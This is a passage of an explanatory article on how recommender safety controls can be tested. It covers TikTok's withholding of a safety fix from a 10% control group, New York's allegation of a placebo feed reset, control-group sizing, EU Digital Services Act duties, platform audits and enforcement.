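People lose interest in dieting as January ends, so most of the fall would have happened anyway. The user control reduced dieting videos by 2 points, a third of the fall in the first row. Instagram would still have kept its promise to show "less", because it didn't specify how much less.

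Tests with real users are also harder to interpret because someone who has just asked for fewer dieting videos may scroll past them faster, and the recommender will react to that too. Researchers can avoid this by using automated test accounts that watch by the same rule whether or not they have pressed the button. An operator can also give some people a placebo, a button that does nothing. This is useful mainly for finding out whether a working control changes how people feel or behave, beyond the effect of believing they have one. It misleads the people who press it, and it isn't needed to find out whether the control changes the feed.

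A feed reset needs a longer test. If the old topics return within a week, the platform may have kept the old profile, or the user may have retrained the recommender by continuing to watch the same things. To tell these apart, researchers could have both reset accounts and new accounts watch every video for the same length of time, whatever its topic. If the old topics return only on the reset accounts, the platform must have kept some of the old profile.

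The list of topics in "Your Algorithm" also needs checking, because a platform's explanations of its own recommendations can be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos these accounts saw, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

### TikTok's control group

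Outsiders can't run such a test on a protection that users can't turn on or off themselves, because only the operator can decide who gets it. In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos, such as those about sadness or extreme dieting, that could be harmful when people watch them repeatedly. It didn't announce that it was withholding the change from about 10% of its American users, or roughly 15 million people.

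This became public in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a confidential 14-page document that TikTok wrote in March 2023 and later handed over in litigation. TikTok compiled it after Bloomberg's journalists asked about teenagers' safety, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. The document reviews the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York whom TikTok randomly selected for the control group on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide the following month.

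TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos that Nasca had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% did break them. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes their explanation that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". It also quotes the reason for leaving some users without them, "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

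The review can't show what Nasca's feed would have contained with the protection, let alone whether he would have lived. The protection was meant to break up clusters of permitted videos, so it may have had little effect on the roughly 750 that broke the rules. TikTok's moderation had failed to remove those, and it could have failed the same way for someone outside the control group. Comparing the control group with users who had the protection would show how much it reduced clusters of permitted videos on average. TikTok must have the data for this, but it hasn't published the result.

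The document also doesn't settle what TikTok's managers intended. They measured how much the protection reduced daily use, but that doesn't show they were unwilling to accept the reduction. They had already given the protection to nine in ten users. Better evidence would be a case where the company dropped or weakened a protection because a test showed that people used the app less.

Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, asked about exactly that in a letter of 19 August, published by the U.S. Senate (2026). They called the decision to withhold the protection "depraved" and set out 13 questions, which also covered:

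- how many people were in each group, how many of them were minors, and every metric that TikTok used to judge the results
- who approved the experiment, and whether anyone considered leaving minors out
- whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand, and what it already knew about repeated exposure to such videos
- what the experiment found about the protection's effectiveness
- every other American experiment since 2019 in which TikTok withheld or weakened a safety feature, and whether it still runs any on minors.

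Stanciuc (2026) observes in *TikTok's safety experiment* that the senators' request for a list of other experiments goes far beyond this one. The senators wanted answers by 1 September. On 2 September, News 12's *Sen. Blumenthal demands answers from TikTok over allegations it disabled safeguards* (2026) reported that TikTok had not publicly responded.

Before the letter, TikTok had told Bloomberg in a statement that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and continued to invest in detecting and removing harmful content. It also described the 2022 test as routine and said it had since refined its testing. Its chief executive, Shou Chew, had told Congress in March 2023, two weeks after the internal review, that teenagers' safety was a core priority. In written answers that May, the company said it did not believe that using TikTok had caused anyone to take their own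 life, and it did not mention the experiment.

### Allegations about a reset that did nothing

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has added these events to a lawsuit against TikTok, along with a separate allegation about a control called "Algo Refresh". The tool was supposed to reset recommendations for users who wanted to escape unwanted or harmful videos. The state claims that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including children, a version that didn't work, so they believed they had reset their feeds when nothing had changed (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok allegedly compared these users with users of the working version to see how long people stayed and how advertising revenue changed.

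According to the lawsuit, a product manager for digital well-being objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". New York also alleges that the working version misled people, because TikTok told them it would reset their recommendations when the change was only temporary. The account of the complaint doesn't show whether the old recommendations came back because TikTok had kept the old profile or because users went back to watching the same things.

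TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations. In a court filing quoted in Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), TikTok confirmed that in some tests a portion of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users. James argues that the experience TikTok gave them was "less safe by design".

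They are using different baselines. Someone in the 2022 control group was no worse off than before the protection existed, but was worse off than the other 90% of users if the protection worked. TikTok's defence is weaker for the reset, the alleged placebo. A girl who thinks she has cleared dieting videos from her feed may wait for them to stop instead of blocking the accounts or deleting the app, so she could be worse off than if TikTok had never offered a reset.

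### What a control group costs

Without control groups, an operator can't tell which of its protections work. Meta's study of hiding the number of likes found almost no benefit, which nobody could have known without testing it. Breaking up clusters of sad videos could even do harm if some of the videos came from people who were helping one another. The senators themselves accept that "testing for effectiveness is common practice". But if a protection does work, the people in the control group go without it while the company tests it.

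Doctors face the same problem in drug trials. They generally accept randomising patients when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, the patients have agreed to take part, and someone will stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. TikTok's users didn't know they were in an experiment, and Nasca's feed evidently didn't trigger any rule for removing him from it.

The commentary *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* finds the split odd because Google first tries new features on a small group and expands them later. It suggests that TikTok already expected the change to be an improvement. However, Google's method would have left even more people unprotected at the start, such as 99% of users if TikTok had begun with 1%.

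The size of the control group is harder to justify. How many people a test needs depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. Suppose that 70% of users open the app on a given day, and that 2% of unprotected users get a feed dominated by sad videos. For a comparison with a much larger protected group, the 95% margins of error are roughly:

| People in the control group | Margin for daily use | Margin for share with a feed dominated by sad videos |
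|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.73 points | 0.22 points |
| 150,000 | 0.23 points | 0.07 points |
| 1.5 million | 0.07 points | 0.02 points |
| 15 million | 0.02 points | 0.01 points |

If the protection halved the share of such feeds from 2% to 1%, a control group of 15,000 would easily be enough to detect it. TikTok's group was a thousand times larger. TikTok would need millions of people only to detect something very rare or a very small change, such as a few hundredths of a point in daily use. Companies do care about changes that small, and the reason quoted from the document mentions daily use and core metrics.

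TikTok's own reviewers concluded that the test had been too big and too long. They recommended a control group of less than 1% and a test of seven days, rather than up to a year. They noted that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. Over a week, though, that is less than a four-hundredth of the exposure of 15 million people for a year.

Seven days would be enough to see whether feeds contain fewer clusters, but not to learn the protection's long-run effects on use or well-being. As with YouTube's demotion of trashy videos, the first week's figures might also overstate how much the protection reduces watch time. A small control group could stay unprotected for longer, with anyone whose feed passes a danger threshold moved to the protected version. This would limit the harm, but it would also make the measured difference smaller, because some of the control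 group would get the protection too.

A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team, who hadn't known about the test, told Bloomberg that the control group was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. Excluding minors would have protected them, but TikTok would have learned little about how well the safeguard worked for the users it was most worried about. Test accounts with a declared age of 16 could fill part of that gap, since they can reveal what the recommender would show a teenager without exposing real teenagers to it.

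### What European law requires

Americans learned of these experiments through leaks and lawsuits. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, gives regulators and auditors a right to examine them. It covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue. Several of its articles concern recommenders:

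| Article | What the operator must do | What can stay hidden or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the recommender's main parameters in its terms and conditions, and let users switch if it offers several options | The weights, the trained model and the live settings |
| 38 | Offer at least one option for each recommender that isn't based on profiling | How that option orders posts |
| 34 and 35 | Assess the risks its service poses to society, including those from its recommenders, and reduce them | The data behind the company's own assessment |
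| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | The confidential parts of the report |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Data it can argue are trade secrets or a security risk |

Article 27 covers the coded objective, but an operator can comply without publishing a formula. The act requires the "most significant" criteria in "plain and intelligible language" and defines neither phrase, so platforms and auditors have had to interpret them. A platform could truthfully list "how likely you are to interact with a post" without revealing whether a reply counts as much as 4 likes or 27.

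Article 38 is easier to test, since a feed that doesn't profile its users shouldn't depend on what they watched before. Researchers could give some test accounts a history of football videos and others a history of cookery videos, switch them all to the option without profiling, and compare their feeds. Feeds will differ by chance even between accounts with the same history, so the researchers would need to compare those too. If the football accounts' feeds are no more similar to one another than to the cookery accounts' feeds, the option passes the test. The test accounts should follow nobody, because a platform may legitimately use the list of accounts a user has chosen to follow.

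The act doesn't ban control groups, and Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommenders as a way to reduce risks. But Article 34 requires operators to carry out a new risk assessment before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and that assessment should arguably cover a plan to leave millions of people without a safeguard.

### What the first audits checked

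The accounting firms EY and KPMG carried out the first audits of the large social media platforms. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues read the public reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The auditors followed a standard from financial auditing, whose methods include reading documents, interviewing managers, watching a procedure and repeating it independently. These methods suit a system such as a ledger, where a check that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommender can change with every retraining.

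The auditors examined the same legal duties in quite different ways:

| Platform and auditor | Users' control over recommendations | Advertising aimed at minors |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Reported validating "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube told minors from adults, without giving a method or an error rate |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Confirmed that the options were available and easy to reach | Accepted the age that users had declared; Meta shows no advertisements to those it identifies as minors |
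| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period | Left the detection of users' ages unexamined because of a Commission investigation |

EY came closest to a real test in its check of YouTube. It "determined that the user's selected options influence the main parameters" of the recommender. But the published description doesn't include the size of this influence, so a control that removed only 1% of unwanted videos could have passed. It also doesn't mention any comparison accounts, so any difference EY saw could have been due to chance.

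EY's published description of its work at Meta covers whether the control existed, not whether it had any effect. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two apps have different users and feeds. A non-working reset like the one New York describes would pass this kind of inspection as long as the button was easy to find.

KPMG said it couldn't establish whether TikTok's options had worked for the whole period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the recommenders. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors acknowledged such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones on claims with little published support. If this pattern continues, a company will look better with an auditor that doesn't mention what it failed to check. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, and some researchers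 worry that this makes the auditors dependent on them. Possible remedies include requiring companies to change auditors regularly and having the state fund the audits.

The auditors' checks on advertising have similar gaps. The law forbids platforms from targeting ads by profiling people using sensitive information, such as their health or political opinions. EY confirmed that YouTube offers advertisers no such categories, and KPMG confirmed that TikTok blocks ads containing forbidden keywords. Neither check would detect a permitted category, such as people who watch videos about insulin pumps, that selects mostly the same people as a forbidden one, such as people with diabetes.

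Experiments like TikTok's create another problem for auditors. Suppose an operator withholds a protection from 10% of accounts. An auditor who tests it on one account has a 90% chance of finding that it works. With ten accounts, there is still a 35% chance that all of them have the protection (0.9¹⁰), and it takes 29 accounts to get that chance below 5%. Even then, the auditor might dismiss one odd result as a glitch. It would be simpler to ask the company for a list of its live experiments and the number of people in each.

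Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also use test accounts. Little in the existing standard seems to prevent this, since it already allows auditors to repeat a procedure themselves. An official auditor could also combine the results with internal settings that academic researchers never see. The criticism of the audits is limited, though, because the researchers couldn't read the confidential annexes, which might describe a more thorough method, and because the reports come from the first year of a new system.

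### Fines, and data for researchers

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. It found that X's blue checkmark misled people, because anyone could pay for one without X properly verifying who they were. It also found two faults that made the platform harder for outsiders to check: an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and unnecessary barriers for researchers who wanted public data.

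The Commission's case against TikTok addresses the recommender more directly. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the act, citing its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding, which isn't final, and can reply to the evidence or offer changes. The charge concerns risks that TikTok allegedly failed to assess and reduce, so the Commission could prove it without showing that anyone wanted users to become addicted.

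Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. They can ask platforms for information that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. The Commission said in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had probably broken this rule too, by making their procedures too burdensome. Since that month, researchers have also been able to apply to national regulators for internal data that they need to study risks to people in the EU. The Commission's rules for this route mention the results of A/B tests, which are experiments like TikTok's. Access to these results could be the most valuable part of the law for measuring a feed's effects, because the companies have already run thousands of randomised experiments that no outsider could afford. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

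Regulators can go further and, under Article 40, require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommenders. The Commission could therefore ask TikTok most of the senators' 13 questions, as they apply to its European users, and fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer.

The two senators' letter carried no such penalty. The senators also sponsor the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. A Senate committee approved it unanimously the day after Bloomberg's first report. But the House has passed its own bill without that duty, and Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, considered the Senate's version unlikely to become law in the current session.

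For now, American families mostly depend on the courts to force disclosure. Nasca's parents sued TikTok in 2023, but a judge dismissed the case under Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Their appeal is pending. Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court let a large group of other lawsuits against the platforms proceed, ruling that Section 230 gives companies a defence against liability but not blanket immunity from being sued. Outsiders can learn more when a lawsuit proceeds, because a company that has to defend itself usually has to hand over documents, though a court can seal them, as one did with TikTok's review.
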